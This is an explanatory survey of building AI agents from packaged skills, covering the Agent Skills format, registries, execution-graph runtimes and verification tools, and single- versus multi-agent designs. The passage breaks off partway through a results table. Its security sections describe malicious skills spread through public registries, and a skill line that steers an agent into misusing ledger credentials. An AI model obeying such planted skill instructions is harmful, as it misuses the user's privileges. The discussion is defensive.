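# Building AI agents from interchangeable skills: composition, replacement at runtime, and security

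## What is a skill, and what does it mean to build an agent from skills?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions over several steps, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives an observation, reasons about it, requests an action, and receives the result as its next observation. Since the model only produces text, other software, called the harness, has to do the rest. The harness assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the conversation and the results of earlier actions, runs the model's tool calls, and keeps the session going until the task ends. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, combines a harness with one of the company's Claude models.

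An agent can have many tools and still handle a task badly. It may have a search tool but no guidance on when a search is worth making, or an interface to an accounting system but no instructions for handling a failed entry. Zhou and colleagues call this the procedural gap. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent must work out the same routine again in each new session, because the transcript is lost when a session ends. Putting every procedure into the prompt uses tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on every turn, and retraining the model is too slow for procedures that depend on a company's own software and conventions.

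A skill is a package of instructions, and optionally scripts and data, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. Its author can write, version and distribute it without changing the model or the harness. Building an agent from skills means supplying a general-purpose model and harness with task knowledge in packages that someone can add, exchange or remove one at a time.

An agent that handles expense claims might have four skills. The first, `read-receipt`, extracts the merchant, date, amount and currency from a photographed receipt. The second, `convert-currency`, converts the amount into the company's own currency, and the third, `classify-expense`, assigns the claim to a category such as travel or meals. Both use the output of `read-receipt`, but they do not depend on each other. The last, `post-to-ledger`, uses both the converted amount and the category to write the entry into the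 accounts. These dependencies form an execution graph, which can be drawn as boxes and arrows. If the company changes its accounting software, it should be able to replace `post-to-ledger` without changing the other three skills.

### The Agent Skills format

The common packaging for skills is Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic created and later opened to others. The current rules, in Agent Skills' *Specification*, require very little. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The author may add a `scripts` folder for executable code, a `references` folder for documentation, an `assets` folder for templates and data, and any other files. SKILL.md opens with a short block of named fields in YAML, a plain-text notation for data. The instructions follow in ordinary Markdown text, with no restriction on their form. The opening of `read-receipt` might look like this:

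```yaml
---
name: read-receipt
description: Extracts merchant, date, amount and currency from receipts. Use when a user submits a receipt or an expense claim.
compatibility: Requires Python and an image library
metadata:
  version: "1.2"
allowed-tools: Read
---
```

Only the first two fields, the name and the description, are compulsory. The name may have up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and must match the name of the folder. The description may have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The optional fields are a licence, a free-text note of up to 500 characters on what the skill needs from its environment, an open-ended map of metadata, and a list of pre-approved tools.

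The specification defines no version field. The version number in the example sits under `metadata`, as it does in the specification's own example, and a harness need not read it. Google Cloud's *Frontmatter*, which documents the fields in the company's skill catalogue, also leaves version numbers to the metadata map. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, collected skills from four public marketplaces in June 2026 and found that only one, ClawHub, supplied version information. Two valid copies of `convert-currency` can therefore have different contents but identical required fields. The specification itself had no version number by October 2026, according to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), although Anthropic has proposed numbered releases.

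The `allowed-tools` field is labeled "Experimental", with a warning that support may vary between agents. It also does less than its name suggests, for reasons given below under permissions.

Skills load in three stages, an approach called progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill. When a task requires a skill, the full text of its SKILL.md is added to the model's context (the text the model can read at that moment). The recommended limit for this file is 5,000 tokens. Bundled files are loaded only if the instructions refer to them and the task requires them. An agent with 20 skills therefore starts with some 2,000 tokens of descriptions, whereas loading all 20 SKILL.md files in full could take 100,000. Many skills are well under the limit, and SKILL.md averaged 2,078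 tokens across the 11,497 software-engineering skills that Cao and colleagues analysed.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates the stages with a skill for PDF files. When a user asks Claude to fill in a form, Claude runs a shell command to read the skill's SKILL.md, finds a reference to a separate file on forms, and reads that too. The skill also includes a Python script that lists a form's fields. Claude can run the script without loading the script or the PDF into context, which saves tokens and gives the same result each time.

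*How to add skills support to your agent*, the Agent Skills project's guide for harness developers, notes that most harnesses let the model decide when to move from the first stage to the second and use no keyword rules. A good skill may therefore never load if its description is vague. Users can also call a skill by name, usually with a slash command, and the harness then inserts the skill's text itself.

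According to the guide, the harness should also keep a skill's instructions when it shortens a long conversation, because an agent that loses them continues without any visible error. It should have a fixed rule for choosing between two skills with the same name. By convention, a skill in the project folder overrides one in the user's personal folder. This is convenient for teams, but a freshly downloaded project containing a `convert-currency` folder would override the user's own skill of that name. The guide therefore recommends loading project skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted.

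### Tools, MCP servers, plugins and specialists

Skills are easily confused with four other things from which people build agents. One is a tool, which is a callable function or service with a fixed interface, such as a function that takes two currency codes and a date and returns an exchange rate. The skill `convert-currency` would use that tool and add instructions to use the rate on the date of the receipt, fall back to the previous working day if there is none, and round to two decimals. The line between tools and skills can blur. Badhe and colleagues count a web interface as a tool, but as a skill once someone has packaged it with retries, fallbacks and the handling of results. They also point out that skills are harder to check in advance, because software can check a tool call against its declared interface before running it but can only partly check instructions in free text.

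A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools and data to agents through a common protocol, so developers do not have to write a new connection for every pairing of agent and service. The accounting system in the example might have one. According to Zhou and colleagues, MCP solves a problem of interoperability by letting an agent reach the ledger, while a skill supplies the procedure for posting to it.

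A plugin is a larger package that may contain several of these parts. ITmedia's *煩雑化するAIスキル・MCPに一石を投じる共通規格「Agent Plugins 1.0.0」* (2026) reports on a common plugin format that maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel drew up and Google announced in August 2026. A plugin in this format is a folder with a small manifest, a `skills` subfolder and a file of MCP server settings. One such folder could hold all four expense skills and the connection to the ledger. If the server fails to start, the harness still loads the skills. Google advises that a single skill doesn't need a plugin.

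A specialist is a second agent, with its own context, that does part of a task for an orchestrating agent. Loading the `classify-expense` skill adds instructions to the current agent's context, whereas delegating to a classification specialist starts a separate session that returns only its answer. Some harnesses can combine the two approaches by running a skill in a separate session and returning a summary, as the Agent Skills guide describes. The same skill folder can then be used either way.

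Most skills are prose. Cao and colleagues sorted the software-engineering skills in their sample by main component and found that 63.8% consisted of instructions alone, 18.6% were chiefly documentation, and only 13.6% were built around scripts, libraries or applications. Software engineering is the field where one would expect the most code, so the share of code-based skills may well be lower in other fields.

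### From research libraries to a shared standard

Reusable skills are older than the format. Badhe and colleagues trace them through several phases of research: prompting methods such as ReAct, which had models alternate between reasoning and acting; systems such as Toolformer, which trained models to call tools; and then agents that kept material from one task to use in the next. The usual example of the last group is Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the game Minecraft. It saved successful routines as code in a library and retrieved them for later tasks. Other projects from the period, such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, broke software development into reusable workflows. In most of this work, the library belonged to one research system, and nobody expected other people's agents to load it.

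Anthropic released skills as a folder convention in October 2025. According to its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company developed them while working on Claude Code, which handled general work well but lacked the procedural knowledge of particular businesses. Within weeks of the release, outside developers had published thousands of skills and written loaders for competing agents.

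On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard. Two days later, OpenAI added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, a developer's note from that week, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified", citing the metadata and tool fields. A format this small is easy to adopt, and more than 70 agent platforms had done so by October 2026, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. But the metadata and tool fields are still as loosely specified as they were then.

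On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that already managed MCP. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals. According to KIberblick, the next steps under discussion include a formal process for proposing changes and a set of security guidelines.

Counts of existing skills vary widely. Anthropic reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much skills help agents, counts 2.01 million after removing duplicates within each source but not between sources. Cao and colleagues began with 775,790 search results and had 25,139 distinct skills left after removing duplicates. Part of that drop comes from their method, since 110 overlapping search terms would return the same skill many times. But people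 also copy skills freely between repositories, so the headline totals are better read as counts of listings than of distinct skills.

### Registries

Someone who wants a skill for reading receipts will probably look in a registry, a catalogue where users find and install skills. Zhou and colleagues list five large ones as of spring 2026: SkillsMP with over 700,000 entries, SkillNet with over 300,000, Skills.sh and SkillHub with 80,000 to 90,000 each, and ClawHub with over 40,000. Their sizes are hard to compare because they collect skills differently and serve different users. SkillsMP and Skills.sh mostly index skills that people have put on the code-hosting site GitHub, while ClawHub lets people publish to it directly and mainly serves users of one agent, OpenClaw.

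The more important difference is who decides which skills get in and what users learn about them. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, describes registries that admit skills centrally and let users fetch the ones they want, and systems that push skills out to other users. It also describes package managers, which check that a skill conforms to the format and install it for a limited scope, and governed collections, which revise skills only on evidence from use. Large public registries have looser controls than package managers or governed collections.

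Skill registries differ in what they rate. Cao and colleagues found that ClawHub shows the results of two security scanners and five checks by a language model, such as whether the credentials a skill requests fit its purpose. SkillHub scores qualities such as clarity and practicality. SkillNet rates completeness and likely running costs, among other things, and SkillsMP supplied no ratings. None of these schemes tests whether a skill carries over from one setting to another. *SkillsVote* (2026), which proposes a governed collection of its own, warns that names, descriptions and popularity don't show whether a skill's files are complete or whether it fits the environment where it will run. Attackers have also used public registries to distribute malicious skills.

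### Whose permissions a skill uses

Installing a skill usually means copying a folder. This does not create a separate account or process. When `convert-currency` loads, its text joins the same context as the user's request, the same model reads it, and the same harness runs whatever calls the model makes. The operating system treats all of this as one program with the rights of the user who started it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) states that installation gives a skill no privilege that the session did not already have, but lets the skill direct the agent that holds the session's privileges.

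In the expense-claims agent, `convert-currency` needs only an exchange rate. But the session also holds the ledger credentials, because `post-to-ledger` needs them, so a faulty or malicious line in the currency skill could lead the agent to write to the accounts. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Some platforms reduce this risk. Google Cloud's *Agent skills*, for example, describes running all bundled scripts in isolated environments under access policies. That limits what a script can reach, but the skill's instructions still influence what the agent does outside the sandbox.

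Pandey and colleagues tried to measure how much authority skills can use. They had language models read 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub in full, and inferred from the files that half could run shell commands, 31% could contact the network and 13% could get at credentials. The sample deliberately leaves out the most popular skills and the unused ones. They also ran nearly every listing in a sandbox, but this does little to confirm the shell figure, because most ran once without a control, and where there was a control, shell use appeared in it every time.

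Badhe and colleagues write the rule for a careful harness as T<sub>s</sub> ⊆ T<sub>permitted</sub>: a skill may activate only if the current context permits every tool it declares. The Agent Skills format makes this rule hard to apply because declaring tools is optional, and in at least one major agent a declaration only removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools, leaving all others callable. Of the 6,061 listings whose fields Pandey and colleagues could parse, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those understated what their files could do. Several groups have proposed proper permission declarations, and lockfiles to fix which version an agent runs. Even an honest list of tools would be a weak guide to what a skill can do, since a skill with shell access can use it to do most of what the unlisted tools allow.

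## How are skills joined into a graph and run?

The simplest way to use several skills in one task is to load them all and let the model coordinate them. Someone writes a procedure in prose, such as "read the receipt, convert the amount and pick a category, then post the entry". At each turn, the model decides which skill to use next and which earlier result that skill needs. This works in any harness that supports skills and is probably good enough for two skills in a fixed order.

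Keeping track of a task gets harder with more skills, because the conversation is the only record of what the agent has finished. According to Shu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents*, the model has to track the order of the steps, which branches can run independently, where branches join, and what output each later step needs. An agent can get this wrong even if every step looks reasonable on its own. For example, if a receipt shows 80 dollars and `convert-currency` returns 70 euros, both numbers are in the context, and the agent may post 80 euros. Early mistakes do the most damage. Badhe and colleagues cite studies of failed runs in which early errors spread into later reasoning. The agents rarely noticed, and kept looping or ran out of steps.

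An execution graph stores the order of the skills and the hand-offs between them as data that a program can follow, rather than leaving them in the conversation. Someone has to choose the skills first, which is a separate problem when the library is large.

### Nodes, edges and bindings

Shu and colleagues built a system called MetaSkill that runs such graphs. They write a plan as a pair P = (Γ, L), where L holds a plain-language instruction for each step and Γ = (V, E, κ, b) is the graph:

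- V is the set of nodes. Each node is one invocation of a skill, so a skill that the task needs twice gets two nodes.
- E is the set of edges. An edge from u to v means that v cannot start until u has finished. The edges may not form a cycle.
- κ assigns a skill package to each node.
- b holds the bindings. A binding is a template for a node's input, with slots for the user's task and for the stored outputs of earlier nodes.

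The expense-claims graph has four nodes and four edges, one for each dependency. The edges determine when a skill may start, but its inputs come from the bindings. If the author drew the edge from `classify-expense` to `post-to-ledger` but forgot the binding, `post-to-ledger` would wait for `classify-expense` to finish and then start without the category.

Shu and colleagues use three tests to decide which relations belong in the graph. A relation must hold across separate skill invocations, it must name a specific node or output, and a program must be able to tell whether the run followed it without judging the quality of the work. "Post only after converting" passes all three tests, but "Choose the most sensible category" fails the third, so it stays in the skill's own instructions.

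### How MetaSkill runs a graph

MetaSkill's runtime, the program that executes the graph, works as follows:

1. It validates the graph once, before anything runs. It rejects a graph that uses a node name twice, depends on a node that does not exist, or contains a cycle.
2. It computes which nodes are ready. With T for the finished nodes and U for those that have not started, the ready set is Q = {v ∈ U : pred(v) ⊆ T}, where pred(v) stands for the nodes that v waits for.
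3. It fills in the bindings of the ready nodes from the stored outputs.
4. It dispatches at most K ready nodes, which can run at the same time.
5. It stores the output of each node that finishes, and returns to step 2 until no nodes are left.

Each skill runs in a fresh context that contains its own instructions, the original task, the local instruction from L and the filled-in input. The stored output is the text that the agent wrote during that step. In the experiments, a binding passed on at most 6,000 characters of any earlier output. Anything longer must be passed as a file in a shared folder, which every skill in the run can read regardless of the graph's edges.

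Suppose that reading a receipt takes 10 seconds, converting 4, classifying 6 and posting 5, and that K = 2. The schedule is then:

| Skill | Waits for | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-receipt` | nothing | 0 s | 10 s |
| `convert-currency` | `read-receipt` | 10 s | 14 s |
| `classify-expense` | `read-receipt` | 10 s | 16 s |
| `post-to-ledger` | `convert-currency` and `classify-expense` | 16 s | 21 s |

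Running the skills one after another would take 10 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 25 seconds. Running the two middle skills in parallel reduces this to 21 seconds. A larger K would not help, because reading, classifying and posting must run in order and together take 21 seconds. This longest chain is the critical path. A faster `convert-currency` would not help either, because it is not on that path. Cutting `classify-expense` from 6 seconds to 4 would save 2 seconds, but speeding it up further would save nothing unless conversion, which also takes 4 seconds, became faster too.

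Parallel steps can also interfere with each other. If the two middle skills both update `claim.json` in the shared folder, one may overwrite the other's changes. MetaSkill's validation would not detect this conflict, because it checks only node names and dependencies, and the graph has no edge between the two skills.

### Does it matter who follows the graph?

Shu and colleagues compared three ways of coordinating the same skills. They used all 20 tasks in the AgentSkillOS benchmark that call for two to four skills and produce files such as documents, slides or videos. For each task they prepared one plan and froze it before the evaluation. In the NL-SOP condition, the agent received the plan as a prose procedure that listed the steps and their prerequisites but not which output feeds which input. In Prompt Graph, the agent received the full graph as text and had to follow it unaided. In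 MetaSkill, the runtime executed the graph.

They ran each condition three times per task on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the resulting files in pairs without knowing which system had produced them. It judged each pair in both display orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The score is the share of pairs that MetaSkill won, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means parity.

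| MetaSkill against | Model | Score (95% interval) | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-SOP | GLM-5.2 | 0.567 (0.433 to 0.692) | 23 | 15 | 22 |
| NL-SOP | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.558 (0.467 to 0.650) | 22 | 15 | 23 |
| Prompt Graph | GLM-5.2 | 0.550 (0.425 to 0.667) | 22 | 16 | 22 |
| Prompt Graph | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.658 (0.575 to 0.742) | 28 | 9 | 23 |

MetaSkill scored above 0.5 in all four comparisons, but the interval excluded parity only against Prompt Graph on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test found no clear difference on either model between MetaSkill and plain prose, which is what most people use today. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MetaSkill's margin over Prompt Graph was larger than its margin over prose, so putting a graph into that model's prompt may have been slightly worse than giving it a written procedure, but the published results don't compare those two directly.

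The comparisons with other agent systems, all on GLM-5.2, look similar. MetaSkill scored 0.625 against OpenClaw (interval 0.525 to 0.725), 0.575 against Hermes Agent (0.433 to 0.717), and 0.542 against AgentSkillOS's own planner with the same skills available (0.425 to 0.650). Only the OpenClaw interval excludes parity, and in that comparison the two systems also had different tools.

Shu and colleagues also checked the execution records of MetaSkill's 60 runs on GLM-5.2. All 264 nodes completed, none of the 282 dependencies was out of order, and all 270 references to earlier outputs pointed to a recorded node and inserted some text. This confirms that the runtime works as designed. Skills overlapped in time in only 18 of the runs. The audit did not cover the agents in the other two conditions, so it is still unclear how often a model breaks the order on its own. That rate would be better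 evidence of the need for a scheduler than the quality scores are.

It is also hard to tell which part of MetaSkill produced the gain on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because MetaSkill differs from Prompt Graph in which program is in charge, what context each skill gets, and how it handles dispatching and errors. Giving every skill a fresh context might account for much of the gain. Several of the authors work at TokenRhythm, the company behind OpenSquilla, the agent on which MetaSkill runs, and nobody has yet published an independent replication. The results are consistent with a modest benefit, but most are also consistent with no benefit.

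### Graphs inside a skill: the Agent Instruction Protocol

MetaSkill leaves the inside of each skill as its author wrote it. Blumenfeld and Webber (2026), in *AIP*, apply the same idea within a single skill. Their Agent Instruction Protocol (AIP) extends the Agent Skills format, and replaces most of the free text in SKILL.md with a graph of steps in YAML. A step contains either a script, for work that should come out the same every time, or a description in natural language, for work that needs judgment. In this format, `convert-currency` might look like this:

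```yaml
steps:
  - name: choose-rate-date
    description: >
      Use the date on the receipt, or the previous
      working day if there is no rate for that date.
    inputs: [receipt-date]
    outputs: [{name: rate-date, type: string}]
  - name: convert
    script: scripts/convert.py
    inputs: [amount, currency, rate-date]
    outputs: [{name: converted-amount, type: float}]
```

The second step takes the first step's `rate-date` output as input. This connection is a typed edge because it specifies both the name and the type of the value. Authors can also set the order of steps without passing data between them, mark steps as parallel, or offer a choice between alternatives.

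AIP includes a compiler, itself a skill, that guides an agent in turning existing skills, documentation or code into a graph, so experts do not have to write one by hand. The agent writes scripts for the deterministic parts and keeps the original text in the package. Validation against a schema then catches missing fields and mismatched types, and the agent must settle points the prose left vague.

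AIP has no scheduler yet. The agent loads the whole graph into its context and follows it by its own reasoning, so the current version is closer to the Prompt Graph condition than to MetaSkill. Blumenfeld and Webber leave a runtime that enforces the graph to future work.

A test of AIP covered 27 tasks from SkillsBench, with five trials per task. Claude Opus 4.7 compiled the human-written skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used either the original or the compiled version. With the compiled skills, the mean reward rose from 0.599 to 0.705 and the pass rate from 53.3% to 67.4%. They did better than the originals on 12 tasks, worse on 2 and equally well on 13 (p = 0.011). On a task to find an intrusion in network traffic, Sonnet succeeded in all five trials with the compiled skills, up from two with the originals, and took less than half the time.

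The graph may not be the cause, however. In compilation, a stronger model also writes working code in advance for a weaker one. Blumenfeld and Webber acknowledge this and propose a test that keeps the scripts but turns the graph back into prose. Until someone runs that test, the scripts explain the result at least as well as the graph's edges do. Expert knowledge clearly mattered. In an early trial, skills that the compiler wrote from the task description alone passed 0 of 15 runs, while the human-written ones passed 11 of 15.

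Putting procedures into code can make an error repeat on every run, but it can also make the error easier to trace. During development, the compiled skill for writing offer letters looked up a template field as `RELOCATION` when the field was called `RELOCATION_PACKAGE`, and all five trials failed in the same way. An agent could trace the fault because it was in a single step, and after a change to the compiler's instructions all five trials passed. The team repaired a bicycle-rebalancing skill in the same way. Both tasks are also among the 27 in the evaluation, so the compiler was partly tuned on tasks used to test it.

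### What a check of the graph can catch

The wrong field name in the offer-letter skill got past schema validation, but software can find other mistakes in a graph before anything runs. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, extract graphs from four agent frameworks and run six checks on them. Unlike MetaSkill's graphs, these may contain loops and conditional branches, which gives execution more ways to go wrong. In an expense agent with such branches, the checks would look for the following:

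- **Unreachable exits.** No path leads from the start to the step that closes the claim.
- **Loops without a way out.** The agent asks for a better photo, reads it and asks again, and no edge leads to a rejection or to a human.
- **Dead ends.** A branch for foreign receipts converts the amount, but nobody connected it to `post-to-ledger`, so the claim silently stops.
- **Malformed routers.** A step that should choose between branches has an edge without a condition.
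- **Undeclared tools.** A tool step does not name the tool it calls.
- **Missing human steps.** Company policy requires an approval, and the graph has none.

When a check fails, the program prints a path that leads to the fault. An ordinary test would find a dead end only if it took the branch leading to it. The checks are standard graph searches and took about 105 milliseconds on a graph with 5,000 nodes. Xavier and colleagues found structural defects in 5 of 18 workflows, but they wrote all 18 themselves and planted the defects, so the figure doesn't show how common such defects are.

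The basic check for human approval only tests whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. A stricter version removes all human steps and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches `post-to-ledger`, some path bypasses the approval. Agentproof also has a small language for rules about order, such as "if a deployment occurs, an approval must follow". According to the published transition rules, a workflow violates this rule only if it deploys a second time before any approval, so one that deploys once and never gets approval would pass. For a company that wants approval before posting, the stricter graph check is the better choice.

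Liu (2026) is mainly concerned with endless loops. The paper, *λ_A*, translates agent configuration files into a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language for functions. A loop limited to n steps becomes a recursion of at most n rounds, which Liu proves always ends if every call to a model or tool returns. The limit also caps the cost. The theorem counts one call per round, so its cap for 20 rounds at one cent per call is 20 cents. But Liu's own tests allow two calls per round, one to the model and one to a tool, which doubles the cap to 40 cents.

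Liu used these rules to audit 835 agent configurations from GitHub and found 94.1% of them structurally incomplete, mostly because developers had put the missing parts elsewhere. The most common finding, in 483 files, was that the agent had no tool for ending its loop. In 300 of these, the framework ends the loop in its own code, and another 95 have a step limit as a fallback. In the remaining 88, about 11% of all the files, there is a real risk that the agent won't stop.

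The other findings should be discounted similarly. Liu inspected 50 of the reported errors by hand, excluding files for CrewAI, a framework that keeps its tool definitions in Python. Only 27 (54%) were real. In the other 23, Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing field. When the checker also read the Python code, its precision rose to 96% on the same 50 cases and to 100% on a larger sample of 175. For the CrewAI cases in the larger sample, Liu relied on knowledge of the framework and did not inspect each file. Skills are similarly difficult to check because their meaning is spread across SKILL.md, scripts and whatever the harness adds.

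### Mismatched types and missing fields

λ<sub>A</sub> gives every model call the type Str → Str, meaning text in and text out, so most of its type checking does not distinguish an amount from a category. It would accept a connection from the output of `classify-expense` to the input of `convert-currency` unless the author adds an explicit test on the value. MetaSkill's bindings have the same weakness because they insert any text.

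Named and typed fields allow a stricter check. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) treats each workflow as a function that declares which fields it reads and returns. A compiler walks through the steps and keeps a set S of the fields that are certain to exist at that point. A step x is acceptable only if every field it reads is already in S, written S<sub>in</sub>(x) ⊆ S. After `read-receipt`, S contains the merchant, date, amount and currency. The two middle skills add `converted_amount` and `category`, so S then contains every field that `post-to-ledger` reads.

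Now suppose the company skips the conversion for receipts in its own currency. After a branch, only the fields that both arms produce remain certain, which gives the rule

A(if(p, f, g), S) = A(f, S) ∩ A(g, S),

where p is the condition, f and g are the two arms, and A gives the fields available afterwards. Only one arm produces `converted_amount`, so the field drops out of S and the compiler rejects `post-to-ledger`. The remedy is to have the other arm copy the original amount into `converted_amount`. A developer who tested only with foreign receipts would have missed the problem.

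Typing is the second of four "normal forms", which Shanghooshabad models on the rules for well-designed databases. The first limits each step to one external operation. If `post-to-ledger` also emailed the employee and the email failed, retrying the step could post the claim twice. If the email were a separate step, it could be retried alone. The third form keeps a single copy of any sequence of steps that several workflows share, unless someone decides to keep separate copies. The fourth requires each workflow to list the resources it uses, including those used by the workflows it calls.

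The same declarations show which steps may run in parallel. The compiler links two steps if they conflict over a field or an external resource, and steps with no path between them are independent. This would catch the clash over `claim.json`, provided that both skills declare the file. The compiler checks only the labels, so the person who wrote a step is responsible for ensuring that, for example, a step labelled as one web request makes only one.

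### What lies outside the graph

None of these checks can establish whether a step does its job properly. If `read-receipt` returns 415.00 for a receipt that shows 41.50, the field exists, its type is correct, and every edge passes its check, but the wrong amount goes into the ledger. In a graph of prose skills, most of the content of the nodes can't be proved correct the way the edges can. Other methods are needed to show that a single skill works as it should, or that several harmless skills stay harmless together.

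Graph checks can also raise false alarms. Agentproof treats every path in the graph as possible, including paths that a router's conditions would never allow. Its results hold only for the graph it checked, so if the agent adds a step during the run, the changed graph needs another check.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the other systems by attaching conditions to the steps. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. The system then uses Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, to prove that earlier steps establish everything that later steps require. The proof relies on an assumption, called LLMExec, that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold too. The misread receipt is a case where this assumption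 fails. Language models also write the conditions from the plain-language instructions, so a proof can be valid even if the conditions don't capture what the instructions were meant to achieve.

Even so, across five models, workflows that passed the check outperformed those that failed it by 14.80% on a software-engineering test with 50 hard problems and by 9.07% on 100 questions about AI papers. A language model had generated the candidate workflows, and those that passed may have been clearer and more complete. In that case, the check is useful as a filter even if the proof itself adds little.

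To deal with the assumption, Lean4Agent searches the record of each run for the step where a postcondition failed. Lean or Python code can test conditions with a precise meaning, such as whether an output matches a given data format. A language model judges the rest, both in Lean4Agent and in the follow-up system, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026).

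## When is one agent with many skills better than several specialists?

A developer could build the expense-claims agent in two ways. In a multi-agent design, an orchestrator sends the photo to a receipt specialist, gets back the merchant, date, amount and currency, and passes the other specialists the details they need. Each specialist has only the information in its messages. In a single-agent design, one agent loads `read-receipt` and then the other three skills into the same context, where each later step can use the photo and all earlier results.

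A single agent is usually cheaper than several specialists, and about as accurate, when the steps follow one another and need the same information. Specialists make more sense when parts of a task are independent, when the agent working on one part should not see another, or when each part involves a lot of reading. As the skill library grows, a single agent becomes less likely to load the skills it needs.

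### The case for each design

Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) explains why the company stopped building specialised agents. It had expected agents for coding, research, finance and marketing to need different tools and surrounding software, but found that one agent that writes and runs code could do most of this work. To produce a financial report, for example, Claude Code can fetch data from web services, save it in files and analyse it with Python. Skills supply the specialist knowledge that the general agent lacks, so the company doesn't have to build a new agent for each field.

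This is a vendor's account of its own product, with no measurements. It is mainly an argument against maintaining a separate agent for each field. A general agent can still start several copies of itself, give them different skills and have each do part of a task.

Separate contexts also have advantages. Specialists can work at the same time, and a reviewer that has not seen the author's reasoning is less likely to repeat its mistakes. A harness can also withhold the ledger credentials from the currency specialist. Finally, separate contexts grow more slowly. If each of four steps requires 20,000 tokens of reading and produces a 500-token answer, a single agent ends up with over 80,000 tokens in its context. Each specialist ends up with little more than 20,000, and the orchestrator receives 2,000 tokens of answers.

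*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) provides some evidence of this trade-off from an industrial maintenance benchmark. Splitting a task among several specialists reduced the number of tokens per call but increased the total time. Single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average, but they were mostly on the benchmark's most token-intensive type of task, so the averages don't show which design uses fewer tokens on the same task.

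### Comparisons at equal cost

Specialists have to spend tokens on communication. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as a cost of about 2m, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If each agent uses x tokens for its own work, a chain with L hand-offs costs about

(L + 1)x + 2mL.

If four specialists worked in sequence, each using 2,000 tokens and sending a 500-token message to the next, they would use 4 × 2,000 + 2 × 500 × 3 = 11,000 tokens, including 3,000 for communication. A single agent with the same token limit could use those 3,000 on the task. Shorter messages would use fewer tokens but might leave out something the next specialist needs.

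A multi-agent system may do better just because it uses more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controls for this by giving both designs the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning. Across several model families, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts. The theoretical explanation is that a message can't contain more information about the task than its sender had, so each hand-off can lose information but not add it. The result may not extend to tasks with very long contexts, which a single model may use poorly, or to tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, which these questions rarely allow.

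Budgets are hard to match in practice. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which matched the average reasoning budget at about 4,800 tokens per trial. But the single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while the multi-agent system with a central orchestrator took 27.7. The 2026 paper's protocol caps the budget for every episode and counts hidden reasoning, tool-call arguments and messages between agents towards the cap.

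### Turning specialists into skills

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, treats the choice between the designs as a problem of translation. Li defines a skill as a tuple s = (δ, π, ξ):

- δ is the descriptor, the text by which the agent selects the skill.
- π is the policy, the instructions for carrying it out.
- ξ is the backend, an external tool, or nothing if the model does the work in its own reasoning.

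For `convert-currency`, δ is the description, π contains the rules on dates and rounding, and ξ is the exchange-rate function. Li's procedure for compiling a multi-agent system into a skill library has three steps:

1. Split each specialist's role description into separate abilities.
2. Assign each ability a backend.
3. Turn the connections between specialists into instructions about inputs and outputs. The receipt skill, for example, would have to return the amount and currency in the form that `convert-currency` expects.

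Specialists can be compiled into one agent only if their exchanges can run in sequence, they all see the same history, and they all use the same model. Li concludes that pipelines, routers that distribute work to specialists, and loops between a writer and a critic can be compiled. A loop has no first-to-last order, so the developer has to treat each round as a new step. Debates between opponents, systems whose agents hold private information, and systems that sample several independent answers cannot be compiled. If one agent writes five answers in a single context, it has already seen the first four when it writes the fifth, so the answers are not independent.

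*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) similarly proves that one model can reproduce a workflow whose agents all share that model, with each transcript as likely as it was in the original workflow. It argues that a single agent needs less computation because it can reuse the model's cache of computations for text it has already read, while separate agents have to process shared text again.

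Li tested the translation with GPT-4o-mini on school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (HumanEval) and questions that require several facts (HotpotQA). Each cell gives the multi-agent figure first and the single-agent figure second.

| Test | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Time per task | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 s → 7.5 s | 3 → 1 |
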